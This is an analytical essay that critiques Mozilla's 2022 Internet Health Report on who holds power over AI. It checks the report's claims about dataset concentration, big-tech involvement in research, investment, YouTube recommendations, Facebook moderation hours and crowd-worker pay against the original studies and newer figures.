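# Mozilla's 2022 Internet Health Report, "Who has power over AI?"

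## What Mozilla published in 2022 and how it was made

The Internet Health Report was a series in which the Mozilla Foundation, the American non-profit that owns the maker of the Firefox web browser, assessed how well the internet serves its users. Mozilla calls this "internet health" and judges it by criteria such as privacy, openness, inclusion and decentralization. The fifth edition appeared on 18 July 2022 and was the first to deal with a single subject, artificial intelligence. It consists of a long web page of research findings and charts, called the "facts page", and a season of Mozilla's podcast *IRL* ("in real life"), whose five episodes came out every two weeks until 12 September.

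Mozilla Foundation's launch press release, *AI in Real Life* (2022), opens by claiming that a "growing power disparity" is the top challenge to the health of the internet. Mozilla meant the gap between those who control and profit from AI and those whom it harms. The launch came four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Mozilla was mostly concerned with AI already used inside other products to rank posts in a feed, recognise faces or manage delivery riders.

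### Mozilla's interests in the subject

The Foundation dates from July 2003. It campaigns and makes grants for what it calls trustworthy AI, meaning AI that respects its users and is accountable. Mozilla says the Foundation put $26 million into its programmes in 2023, the year after the report: $17.2 million for grants and fellowships, $6.2 million for campaigns and its festival, and $2.6 million for research. Mozilla tied all of this spending to trustworthy AI. The report's finding that AI was in poor health was therefore also an argument for work the Foundation was already doing.

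The commercial interest is harder to judge because Google is both Mozilla's competitor and a source of its revenue. Mozilla's browser, Firefox, competes with Google's Chrome and runs on Gecko, which Mozilla's *Defending an open web* describes as the only independent browser engine left (an engine is the software that turns a page's code into what the user sees). Google also pays Mozilla to be Firefox's default search engine. In 2022 Mozilla took in $510 million in royalties from search companies, out of about $594 million in total revenue and support, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors’ Report, and Consolidated Financial Statements*. One unnamed customer accounted for about 81% of revenue from customers, down from 83% the year before.

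Fortune (2024) reported that Google paid the whole $510 million. That figure is probably a little high, because Mozilla had contracts with several search providers and 81% of its customer revenue comes to roughly $475 million.

Some of this money reaches the Foundation. Mozilla (2025) says the Foundation's companies generate funds that flow back to it. In 2023, the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from Mozilla entities, including the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox. It received another $7.8 million from donations, grants and government funding. If 2022 was similar, Google indirectly paid for a good part of the report, which argues that companies like Google have too much power.

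The report does not obviously go easy on Google, which makes search payments to Mozilla, or treat it harshly as a rival. The facts page uses Amazon as its worked example of a company that earns money from AI. It also includes a critical study of YouTube, which Google owns, and the podcast features an engineer who left Google over a military project. Neither the running text of the facts page nor the page about the report mentions the search payments.

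The payments continue, though their future is uncertain. In 2024 a US judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. In September 2025 he declined to ban the payments, partly because a ban would harm partners such as Mozilla. The Justice Department appealed. In late July 2026 the department filed a 144-page brief asking the appeals court to annul the refusal and send the question back to the trial court (Belfiore, *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil*, 2026). Mozilla responded that without Google's money it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets" (MediaPost, *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns*, 2026). Both sides have asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

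### From five areas of internet health to one subject

The series began in 2017 as an attempt to make a new term stick. The Foundation and the Corporation had worked out a framework for internet health with five areas: decentralization, openness, privacy and security, web literacy, and digital inclusion. MozillaWiki's *Internet Health Report*, a history of the series on Mozilla's own wiki, calls the report "key to socializing the term". The 2017 edition was a prototype, numbered 0.1. It came with an online forum for discussing what the indicators of internet health should be. (An indicator is a figure that stands in for something broader that nobody can measure directly.)

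The first complete edition followed in 2018, with around fifty articles in four languages. The 2019 edition also came out as an open-access book from an academic publisher. After that the report got smaller. The 2020 edition, which Mozilla published in 2021, was only in English and had charts, three longer articles and a feature on a hundred people. Mozilla counts five editions, including the 2017 prototype but not a 2019 special edition on smart-home devices.

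The 2022 report focused on AI partly because the Foundation had by then narrowed its own programme to trustworthy AI. Earlier editions had covered subjects ranging from undersea cables to codes of conduct in open-source communities. Solana Larsen, the report's editor, gave another reason in *AI IRL & Mozilla's Internet Health Report*, an episode of the Practical AI podcast. She said that with AI, the things that most harm the internet's health are "magnified or amplified", and that much about the technology was still open to change.

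Mozilla Foundation (2022) linked the change of format to the pandemic when it announced the season. After two years of pandemic, it wrote, sitting down alone with a good report "feels like its own brand of social distancing", and a podcast would bring the people in the report closer to its audience. The podcast also suited the plan Larsen described in the interview, in which the facts page would cover who has power over AI and the episodes would cover what anyone could do about it.

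### Who made it, and by what method

The Foundation's Insights team produced the report. Mozilla (2022) credits Larsen as editor, Stefan Baack as data and research analyst, Kasia Odrozek as director of the team and J. Bob Alotta, a Foundation vice president, as executive producer. Outside the Foundation, Pacific Content supported the podcast's research and writing and managed its production, and the design studio Figures designed and coded the charts. Mozilla aimed the report at people who build AI and people who make or influence policy on it, and hoped to get the two groups talking to each other.

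For the facts page, the team compiled other people's research and sometimes redrew it to make it more accessible. "This isn't original research by us", Larsen told Practical AI. Several of the charts show the results of studies of research papers. Larsen had not expected to look at research papers, but academic publishing turned out to have a surprising influence on what businesses build, so papers seemed a good place to find where people make decisions about AI.

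Bridget Todd, who hosted the podcast, recalled that Larsen objected to script lines such as "AI does this" or "the technology does that" because people program the technology to do those things. Todd came to think that this common phrasing benefits the people with the power to decide by hiding them.

Mozilla's mission statement for the series, preserved on MozillaWiki, describes an "opinionated stance" that is "rooted in research and evidence". That is a legitimate approach, and many think tanks take it less openly, but it makes the choice of evidence important, and Mozilla said little about how the team made that choice. On the about page, it describes using research to identify the root causes of problems, then speaking to people in different fields to arrive at recommendations. It does not give the search terms or the rules for including and excluding studies that would be expected in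 a systematic review. Readers can trace most figures to a source but cannot tell which figures the team left out.

The recommendations drew on input from more than 150 people over many months. Mozilla did not say what each of them contributed, but its library entry for the report, Mozilla Foundation's *Internet Health Report 2022* (2022), names many collaborators. Many were Mozilla staff, and others wrote studies that the team was compiling. They include all four researchers who wrote the paper behind the dataset figures and four who wrote the paper behind the figure on corporate funding of research. Their involvement probably helped the team represent those studies correctly, but it is a weaker check on whether the team chose the right studies, since few researchers would argue for leaving out their own paper.

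### The argument on the facts page

The edition is organised around the questions of who has power over AI and who is shifting that power. Mozilla (2022) begins the facts page by defining AI as "shorthand for a wide range of automation and algorithmic processes", including machine learning (software that learns patterns from data), computer vision and the processing of human language.

This definition is very broad. The team's evidence about AI therefore includes the trade in phone location data, the number of surveillance cameras in the world and the number of countries where someone used social media for organised propaganda. All of these have some connection with AI. A camera may feed a face-recognition system, and location data may help a company predict what its customers will do. But a camera may also just record video. A reader interested in machine learning in particular would have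 to decide how much each figure applies to it.

The page has four headings. "Who has power?" covers investment by country and the origins of the datasets that researchers use most. "Who is accountable?" is about big tech, the few largest technology companies, and covers their revenues, the secrecy of their recommendation systems and the amount of data that they and others collect. "Is it fair?" is about the people affected, including Facebook users outside the United States, workers who label data for low pay, gig workers and people whom the police watch or the courts assess with software. "What can be done?" covers remedies such as regulation, audits and datasets that communities control. It also includes the finding that big tech funds much of the most influential research, which readers might expect under "Who has power?"

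Mozilla never defined power. The closest thing to a definition is Larsen's remark to Practical AI that the page shows how the technology is "distributed, controlled, who dominates in that space" and who makes more money from it. Those are at least three different things, since a company can earn a great deal from AI while having little say over how others build it, and a university can shape a whole field by releasing a free dataset that earns it nothing.

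The facts page lists separate indicators, measured in dollars, papers, hours and cameras, which Mozilla did not combine into a score for power. An index would put such measures on a common scale, weight them and add them up to rank countries or companies and compare one year with the next. The leading places are not always the same from one indicator to the next. The United States and China lead by a long way in private investment, but the 12 institutions behind more than half of the use of benchmark datasets (shared data that researchers use to test and compare their models) are in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong. Mozilla called investment "just one indicator" of how differently the world experiences the rise of AI.

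I would not hold the lack of an index against the report, if the claims stayed as modest as the method.

The press release went further, calling the disparity "growing" and the internet's "top" challenge. Showing that it is growing would require measuring the gap at two dates. Showing that it is the top challenge would require comparing it with the others, which an edition on a single subject could hardly do.

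### The sources behind it

At the foot of the facts page is a list of 55 sources. Sorted by kind, they come out as follows.

| Kind of source | Entries |
|---|---|
| Advocacy groups, think tanks, university institutes and others | 16 |
| Mozilla's own pages and publications | 11 |
| Research papers | 8 |
| Journalism, including one opinion article | 8 |
| Documents from companies, consultancies, data vendors and investors | 7 |
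| Pages describing particular datasets | 5 |

The sorting involves some judgement. One entry covers several big tech companies' annual reports and press releases over five years, and the largest group includes both Stanford University's AI Index and Wikipedia's article on the male gaze.

One entry in five is Mozilla's. Most of these describe its principles or programmes and report no findings, but two report investigations, the YouTube study and a test of personalised pricing with the campaign group Consumers International. The team did no original research for the page, but some of the research it compiled was Mozilla's, which slightly qualifies Larsen's remark on this.

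Eight of the items on the list, about a seventh, are research papers. Five of them have at least one author who is a named collaborator on the report. Abeba Birhane, who studies the values and biases built into AI, co-wrote three of the papers. The papers matter more than their number suggests, because the claim about where benchmark datasets come from relies on just one of them.

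## Who builds AI: counts of datasets, papers and money

### Datasets

Mozilla's claim about benchmark datasets comes from *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), a study of which datasets machine-learning researchers use and who made them. Researchers judge new methods by their scores on benchmark datasets, so whoever makes a widely adopted one has some influence over what the field counts as progress.

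The team took its records from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that Facebook researchers created. Volunteers added results and tasks to the catalogue by hand, and software searched for other papers that mentioned the same datasets. The team downloaded the catalogue in June 2021 and focused on the years 2015 to 2020. To see how evenly researchers spread their attention, it grouped papers by task, such as image generation or sentiment analysis, and looked at the 133 larger tasks.

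For each task the team calculated a Gini index, which economists normally use to measure inequality of income. Here datasets take the place of people, and usages take the place of money. (A usage is one paper using one dataset, so a popular dataset counts many times.) If a task has $n$ datasets, $x_i$ is the number of usages of dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of usages, the index is

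$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The team then multiplied $G$ by $n/(n-1)$ to correct a bias in small samples. A result of 0 means researchers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means they all use the same one.

Suppose a task has ten datasets, each from a different university, and that one dataset has 55 of the task's 100 usages while the other nine have 5 each. One university then made 10% of the datasets but accounts for 55% of the usages, and the corrected Gini index is 0.5. Real tasks tended to be more lopsided, with a median index of 0.60 in 2020. Koch and colleagues estimated a rise of about 0.11 since 2015, after allowing for the size and age of the tasks. The trend was weaker in language processing, where the index rose or fell depending on the statistical model they chose.

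Mozilla wrote that "more than half of the datasets" came from 12 institutions, but Koch and colleagues found that datasets from 12 institutions account for more than half of the *usages*. In the invented example, Mozilla would have credited one university with more than half of the datasets when it had made one in ten. The real gap is probably large too, because most datasets are rarely used. Of the 4,384 datasets the team found on the site, 3,760 were each used in fewer than five papers.

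Dataset usage is arguably better evidence of power than the number of datasets made, since a dataset that nobody adopts gives its maker no influence. The mistake therefore doesn't invalidate Mozilla's argument, but it suggests that the rest of the world makes few datasets, which Mozilla denies a few lines earlier.

The number of papers also differs between sources. Mozilla reported more than 26,000, while Koch (2023), in *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gave 43,140. The original paper supports Mozilla's figure. Its analysis of institutions covered 26,535 papers, which contained 43,140 dataset usages because many papers use several datasets. Koch mistakenly described the usages as papers.

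The figure of 12 institutions depends on how the team counted. It assigned each dataset to the institution of the last-named author, so a dataset made at two universities counts for only one. Mozilla's source list credits ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, to both Stanford and Princeton. When the team relaxed its rule for matching papers to datasets, nine institutions accounted for half of the usages, with Princeton, Stanford and Microsoft at the top. The exact number therefore varies with the method, but usage was concentrated in a few institutions under both matching rules.

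Incomplete coverage is a smaller worry. Papers With Code included only 59% of the papers from ten leading conferences, but those papers had received 89% of the citations.

Some concentration is useful, because laboratories can compare results only if they use the same benchmarks. Koch and colleagues measured concentration, but not any harm that results from it. They suggest that elite institutions may steer research through their datasets, though they say evidence for this is outside the scope of the paper. Koch later called the scientific and ethical risks "potential implications of low dataset diversity, not empirical findings".

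Making a dataset does not give an institution much control over it. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrities' faces, after a privacy controversy. According to Koch, researchers kept using it long afterwards, partly because few people had heard about the withdrawal.

In 2023, Koch proposed a study of how the diversity of datasets had changed since the original study. The newest figures instead concern secrecy about how companies train their leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their largest models. Developers released 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 without their training code. Outsiders could count who used ImageNet, but they cannot count who uses data that a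 company keeps to itself. Concentration has therefore changed form, and it is hard to tell whether it has risen.

### Papers

Mozilla's figure for research papers comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021). The team studied 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, comparing papers from 2008 and 2009 with papers from 2018 and 2019. They read each paper and recorded by hand what its authors presented as valuable, whether they mentioned possible harm, and who employed and funded them. Only two of the 100 papers mentioned potential harm.

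Mozilla wrote that "nearly half of the most influential machine learning research papers" are "funded by big tech". This matches the study's figure of 47%, the share of the 2018/19 papers with at least one author affiliated with a big-tech company. An affiliation is the employer or institution that the paper lists for an author, so a paper with ten authors counts if it lists Google for just one of them.

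The team also published a broader figure, which counts papers with either a big-tech author or big-tech funding. The table shows both figures next to the count the team published in 2021.

| Papers with | Earlier count, 2008/09 to 2018/19 | Final count, 2008/09 to 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| A big-tech author | 11% to 58% | 13% to 47% |
| Any corporate author | 24% to 71% | 24% to 55% |
| A big-tech author or big-tech funding | Not available | 21% to 66% |
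| Any corporate author or corporate funding | 43% to 79% | 45% to 79% |

The 47% figure describes who employs the authors, so Mozilla was wrong to label it as funding. If paying a researcher's salary counts as funding, grants should count too, and the right figure is 66%, which means Mozilla understated its own case. If "funded" means only grants and similar support, the text of the study gives no separate figure.

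The earlier count, 58%, also appears in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's doctoral thesis, which includes the same analysis. A blog post, *Corporate Affiliations and Funding of Machine Learning Papers* (2021), quotes it from the version of the paper available at the time. Mozilla's source list dates the study to 2021, but "nearly half" fits only the lower figure in the 2022 version, so Mozilla's team seems to have used the newer figure.

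The researchers must have changed how they selected or classified some papers. A different list of big-tech companies cannot fully explain the drop from 58% to 47%, because the share with any corporate author also fell, from 71% to 55%. With roughly fifty papers in each period, one paper moves a percentage by about two points, so the 11-point drop amounts to five or six papers. That is too few to cast doubt on the rise over the decade, but I would not rely on the exact figure.

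The 15 companies that Birhane and colleagues counted as big tech include Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Samsung, but also OpenAI and Element AI, a Canadian start-up. The most cited papers have corporate co-authors more often than typical papers do. Among the most cited papers from 2018/19, 55% had one. An automated study by Ahmed and Wahed, which Birhane and colleagues cite, found a corporate co-author on 30% of ICML papers and 35% of NeurIPS papers in 2019.

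None of this shows that companies changed what researchers work on. Birhane and colleagues argue that the values they found suit large companies. For example, 84% of the papers presented efficiency as a merit, but only 15% of those presented low resource needs as one. The researchers mostly wanted efficient methods so they could build larger systems, which favours whoever already has the most computers. Birhane's team describes this pattern as "consistent with" a concentration of power, and cites others for the claim that companies cause it. A rival explanation is that companies hired people who would have written influential papers anyway. Birhane's thesis describes how hard companies compete for top researchers. Hiring them is also a form of power, even if their employers don't dictate the results.

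Mozilla's connection to this study went beyond the authors who collaborated on the report. Mozilla Foundation's *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), an entry in the Foundation's research library dated four weeks before the report's launch, presents the study.

Companies now have a larger share of model building than they had of those papers. Stanford HAI reports that industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, while universities alone produced one and the two collaborated on five. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The comparison with papers is inexact, because a model is not the same thing as a paper and the research group Epoch AI chooses these models by hand for their performance, historical importance or citations, rather than counting every model.

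American dominance in AI papers has weakened. China produced 33 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, and it now leads in the number of publications. The United States remains ahead in notable models, with 50 to China's 30 in 2025.

### Money

Mozilla took its figures for private investment by country from the 2022 edition of the AI Index. The measure covers deals such as venture-capital funding for AI companies. The current edition counts only companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. The measure excludes takeovers, public share offerings and established companies' spending on their own AI.

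The private investment figures also leave out government money, which matters most for China. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state investment funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. It puts US government spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024. If all the Chinese state money is added to China's private total since 2013, the American total is still more than twice as large. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests that the American lead is real and that private investment figures alone exaggerate it.

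Going by Stanford HAI's totals, American AI companies attracted about four times as much private investment as Chinese ones from 2013 to 2024, and 23 times as much in 2025 ($285.9 billion against $12.4 billion). The American share of the world total rose from about 73% in 2024 to 83% in 2025. Mozilla wrote in 2022 that the United States and China were both far ahead of everyone else. That no longer describes private investment well, because China's total is now much closer to Britain's $5.9 billion than to the American total.

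A few very large deals explain much of this. Investors made 28 deals of more than $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 the year before. OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion round, more than three times China's private total for the year. The number of newly funded AI companies also rose by 71%, but a small group gets most of the money.

However, funding is a poor guide to how capable the resulting models are. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

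Mozilla also cites a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI would contribute $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030. This is weak evidence about power because it estimates the total gain, not who receives it. The firm also advises companies on using AI, so it has some interest in a high estimate, and it made the forecast five years before ChatGPT was released.

The forecast is also hard to check, since nobody can observe what the economy of 2030 would have been without AI. Stanford HAI reports an estimate that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI (software that produces text, images and the like), beyond what they paid for it. But the estimate covers one country and one kind of AI, and it measures benefit to users, not output. Stanford HAI describes the evidence on productivity across whole economies as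 "early and mixed".

Mozilla also compiled the big technology companies' revenues for 2017 to 2021 from their annual reports and press releases. It gave special attention to Amazon, as the tech company with the highest revenue in 2021, and wrote that AI is "key to every major revenue category" Amazon reports.

That may be true, but it doesn't mean the revenue came from AI. Suppose someone buys a $30 kettle on Amazon after seeing it recommended. An outsider adding up sales would attribute the full $30 to AI, but much of that money goes on buying, storing and delivering the kettle, and the customer might have found it through an ordinary search or bought another one. AI's contribution is the difference between what Amazon earned and what it would have earned without the recommendation, which can't be worked out from the annual report. Amazon could estimate it by turning recommendations off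 for some customers and comparing their purchases with those of other customers.

Total revenue does show what a company can afford, which is relevant to power. Stanford HAI notes that Google reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025. Not all of that went to AI, but it equals more than half of the figure for all private AI investment in the US, which excludes that spending. More companies now also sell AI itself, so AI revenue can be measured more directly than in 2022. Stanford HAI says these companies' revenue is rising at historically fast rates, along with their spending on computing.

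### Computing power

Mozilla says that engineers, data and "computational power" let countries consolidate their dominance of AI. The body text of the facts page gives no figure for computational power, and none of the 55 listed sources appears from its title to be mainly about computing capacity.

This is a serious gap because computing power connects several of the other indicators. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, and investment matters to developers largely because it buys access to those chips. Birhane describes a "compute divide" in which large companies and elite universities crowd others out of the top conferences because they can afford the machines needed.

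It would also have complicated the account on Mozilla's facts page, which describes the cost of training AI systems as falling and the barriers to building them as lower. The cost of reaching a given level of ability can fall while the cost of competing with the leaders rises. As an example of the first trend, Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But developers have kept using more computing power to train notable models.

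According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and is now equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of that capacity. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and Huawei has a small but growing share. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

Who appears to control AI depends on which of these figures is used. Nvidia designs most of the chips but sells them to others, and a company that rents computing power may own no chips. One manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the leading designs, including Nvidia's, and it began some production in the United States in 2025. In its text, Mozilla does not name Taiwan among the countries powerful in AI, and a count of datasets, papers or investment would give little reason to add it.

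## Who is harmed: platform audits, leaked records and studies of workers

Mozilla is concerned with harms that AI already causes in everyday life. It wrote on the facts page that these harms "disproportionately affect people who are not advantaged by global systems of power".

The host of Practical AI asked whether talk of Terminator scenarios makes such harms harder to see. Larsen replied that the mystique around AI benefits those who use it to exert power. She said the future Mozilla wants to discuss is "not like SciFi future really", because these systems already affect people who are just walking down the street or have never been online.

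The facts page therefore leaves out catastrophic risks, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Evidence of low pay or poor moderation does little to show how likely such events are, so the page is a guide to only some of AI's possible harms.

The most serious claim on the facts page is that "AI is sending people to jail and getting it wrong". This breaks Larsen's rule against writing as if AI, and not people, made the decisions. The wording comes almost unchanged from the title of a 2019 article in MIT Technology Review. A risk-assessment tool gives a judge a score, and the judge decides whether to detain the defendant. A wrong outcome may be the fault of the score, the judge's reliance on it, or both. The page gives no figure for how many people this happens to or how often the tools are wrong.

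Mozilla's claim about who suffers most requires a comparison between disadvantaged people and everyone else. Few of the figures on the page make one.

### Disclosure audits

Mozilla wrote that there is "little to no transparency" about how companies test and use algorithms, including those that recommend and rank content. It cited Ranking Digital Rights, a research group that scores technology companies on their published policies. The group's 2022 scorecard assessed 14 companies, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Tencent, on more than 300 aspects of their policies. Twitter came first with 56 points out of 100. Abrougui, Dheere and colleagues gave none of the companies a passing grade in *Key Findings from the 2022 RDR Big Tech Scorecard* (2022).

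Mozilla's source list names one indicator in particular, which Ranking Digital Rights' *F12. Algorithmic content curation, recommendation, and/or ranking systems* defines through five questions. Assessors check whether a company clearly discloses:

- whether it uses algorithms to choose or rank what users see
- how those algorithms work, including the variables that influence them
- what control users have over the variables
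- whether the algorithms are on by default
- whether users can opt in to them

All five concern what a company tells the public, so a company that clearly describes a harmful system can score higher than one that says little about a harmless system. In the 2025 edition, Alibaba's voice assistant AliGenie scored highest for algorithmic transparency among the four assistants assessed. Yet Ndiwalana writes in *User data fuels Big Tech's algorithms, and there's no opting out* that Alibaba does not let users opt out of having their data used to develop algorithms.

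A company's practices may also differ from its published policies. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal documents that let outsiders compare the two. Rochefort and Rogoff (2021) made that comparison for Ranking Digital Rights and concluded that Facebook "routinely breaks its own rules, especially outside the U.S." They also discuss its public claim that it proactively removed 95% of the posts its systems identified as hate speech, a figure that doesn't account for posts the systems missed.

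Mozilla's phrase "little to no transparency" was stronger than its source's wording. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2022) says that companies "fail to disclose adequate information" about algorithms. Abrougui and colleagues found disclosure "somewhat better" for ranking and recommendation, which Mozilla singled out, than for how companies develop their algorithms. Ranking Digital Rights' *Twitter, Inc* credits Twitter with clearly describing how it ranks and recommends content, but criticises it for giving users too little control. Mozilla's phrase fairly describes disclosure about how companies develop algorithms, but it is too harsh for ranking and recommendation.

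The next edition came out in April 2025. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) reports that algorithmic transparency has improved overall since 2020. No company scored above 50% overall, and Twitter, by then called X, fell from first place to seventh. The Alliance says no company passed 50% in the two previous editions either, which conflicts with Twitter's 56 points in 2022. On algorithms and targeted advertising, no company got half of the available points, according to Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025).

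### YouTube Regrets

Mozilla has also tried to study recommendations without a company's cooperation. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), volunteers installed a browser extension and clicked a button when they regretted watching a video. The extension sent Mozilla details of the video and how the volunteer had reached it. It also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, so Mozilla could calculate rates of regret.

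Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people installed the extension, but only 1,662 of them reported anything. They sent 3,362 reports from 91 countries. YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos, the figure Mozilla put on the facts page.

The figure sounds damning, but its meaning depends on how much of all viewing comes from recommendations. If YouTube recommended 71% of everything the volunteers watched, they would regret recommended videos exactly as often as other videos. More generally, if recommendations account for a share $p$ of viewing, the regret rate for recommended videos, divided by the rate for all other videos, is

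$$\frac{0.71/0.29}{p/(1-p)}$$

The same 71% can therefore support quite different conclusions.

| Share of viewing that YouTube recommended | Regret rate for recommended videos, relative to others |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times as high |
| 70% | 1.05 times as high |
| 80% | 0.6 times as high |

In 2018 a YouTube executive said that recommended videos made up 70% or more of watch time, a figure Mozilla quotes in the study. This is only a rough baseline, because watch time differs from the number of videos and the volunteers may not have been typical viewers. Still, it gives little reason to think that people regret recommended videos more often than others.

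Mozilla left the study's better evidence off the facts page. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Mozilla described the first rate as 40% higher, though the difference between the published rates is about 45%. Hackett (2021), in *YouTube video recommendations stir regrets, Mozilla finds*, called it unsurprising that people were less likely to regret videos they had searched for. Someone who searches for a false cancer cure and believes the video may never report it, even if it seriously harms them.

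People can also regret watching videos that aren't harmful. Mozilla deliberately let volunteers decide what counted as a regret. Research assistants at the University of Exeter reviewed 1,141 of the reports against YouTube's rules, and from their judgements Mozilla estimated that only 12.2% of reported videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended. On the facts page, the 71% figure comes right after a sentence about "false and harmful content", so a reader could easily assume that all the regretted videos fit that description.

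The study also does not give a rate of harm. If the 12.2% applies equally to recommended videos, volunteers reported about 1.7 of these more serious cases per 10,000 recommended videos watched. YouTube estimated that about 17 of every 10,000 views went to videos that broke its rules. The two measures are not identical, but the gap suggests that volunteers reported only a small part of the rule-breaking videos they saw.

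YouTube replied that it had made more than 30 changes in the past year to reduce harmful recommendations. It said that consumption of "borderline" content (videos that come close to breaking its rules) from recommendations was "significantly below 1%". It also said it had been unable to review Mozilla's data or its definition of "regrettable", according to Tubefilter (2021).

YouTube's figure is consistent with Mozilla's, since 13.9 in 10,000 is only 0.14%. Even a small percentage can be a lot of video, because Mozilla estimated that recommendations drove 700 million hours of viewing a day, and 1% of that is 7 million hours.

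The study's most relevant finding on who is harmed is that the regret rate was higher in countries where English is not the main language, at 17.5 per 10,000 videos, than in countries where it is, at 11.0. Mozilla suggests that platforms enforce their rules less well in languages other than English, but acknowledges that differences in how people report or use the internet could also explain the gap. The countries with the highest rates included Germany and France as well as Brazil, so high rates were not confined to poorer countries. The facts page omits the language gap too.

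### Facebook's moderation hours

Mozilla wrote on the facts page that 90% of Facebook's users live outside the United States, but that other countries received only 13% of the moderation hours spent labelling and deleting misinformation in 2020. The 13% comes from internal Facebook documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021.

Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years labeling or removing false and misleading content* (2021) relays the Journal's figure of 2.8 million hours for the United States. If that was 87% of the total, Facebook spent about 3.2 million hours on this work and the rest of the world received roughly 420,000 of them. Per user, the United States received about 60 times as much attention:

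$$\frac{87/10}{13/90} \approx 60$$

Mozilla gave the figure as a share of hours, but other outlets described it differently. BOL News' *Facebook on defensive over work in ‘fragile’ countries* (2021), an AFP report, called it the share of Facebook's anti-misinformation *budget* that went to the United States. Business Standard also wrote of a budget, and included hate speech. A share of hours can differ from a share of a budget because an hour of a moderator's time costs more in some countries than in others.

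Facebook objected that the figure was "out of context". Monika Bickert, who led its content policy, told Business Standard that most of its resources against misinformation went to content from outside the United States. She pointed to more than 80 fact-checking partners working in over 60 languages. The objection is reasonable if the leaked hours exclude the partners' work, but the number of partners does not show how many hours they worked. Facebook would have to publish those hours to settle the matter. Nick Clegg, then a Facebook vice president, conceded in the AFP report that "we need to do more".

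Moderators should arguably spend their time where it prevents the most damage, although the number of users is a more convenient measure. The 2020 presidential election was a reason to spend more time on the United States that year. Moderating American posts may also protect people elsewhere who read them.

But automated moderation tends to work less well in languages for which companies have little training data, which leaves more for human moderators to do. The damage can also be extreme in a country with few users. Mozilla's YouTube study cites UN investigators who said Facebook had created an "enabling environment" for atrocities against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. About 700,000 Rohingya fled the country in 2017. Almost all the hateful posts that Reuters found were in Burmese.

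User share is therefore an imperfect comparison, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of about 60 for the allocation to look even. This gap is the strongest evidence on the facts page that a company's decisions left some people less protected than others. However, the documents' 13% is a share of hours, so it measures Facebook's effort and does not show how much more misinformation people outside the United States saw or believed.

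Meta's *How fact-checking works* explains that in 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, moved to end its independent fact-checking programme in the United States in favour of notes written by users. The programme continued elsewhere, and Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* says that outside the United States the company may show a post to fewer people if a fact-checking partner rates it false. American users may now get less of this one kind of protection than others, so the 2020 figure is not a reliable description of Meta today.

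### Pay on Mechanical Turk and gig platforms

Mozilla wrote that people who label data for AI can spend hundreds of hours on one hour of video for a self-driving car. Some of this work goes to low-wage countries and some to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses pay people small sums for short online tasks.

For Mechanical Turk, Mozilla relied on *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* by Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021). Invisible labor is the unpaid time workers spend finding, waiting for and managing tasks. With this time included, the median wage was $2.83 an hour.

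An invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose a worker completes four hours of tasks for $17, which is $4.25 an hour. To get those tasks, the worker also spends two hours searching and waiting. The $17 then has to cover six hours, and the wage falls to $2.83. In general, if a worker earns $w$ per hour of paid time and a share $u$ of all working time is unpaid, the real hourly wage is

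$$w(1-u)$$

In the example $u$ is one third, so the worker loses a third of the apparent wage.

Deciding what counts as work is the difficult part. A worker who searches lists of tasks for an hour is clearly working. One who leaves the page open while cooking dinner is partly free to do other things, so counting all of that time would understate the wage. But ignoring it would be worse, because workers have to find paid tasks before they can do them.

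Fernandez (2022), in *Top challenge to internet health is AI power disparity and harm*, reported the $2.83 as an average ("average pay as low as"). Half of the workers earned less than the median and half earned more, but the average could be much higher than the median if a few workers earned a lot.

The median is about two fifths of the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. How hard it is to live on depends on where the worker lives. The median covers all work on the platform, including surveys for researchers and other small jobs for businesses, so it is not a measure of pay for labelling AI data in particular.

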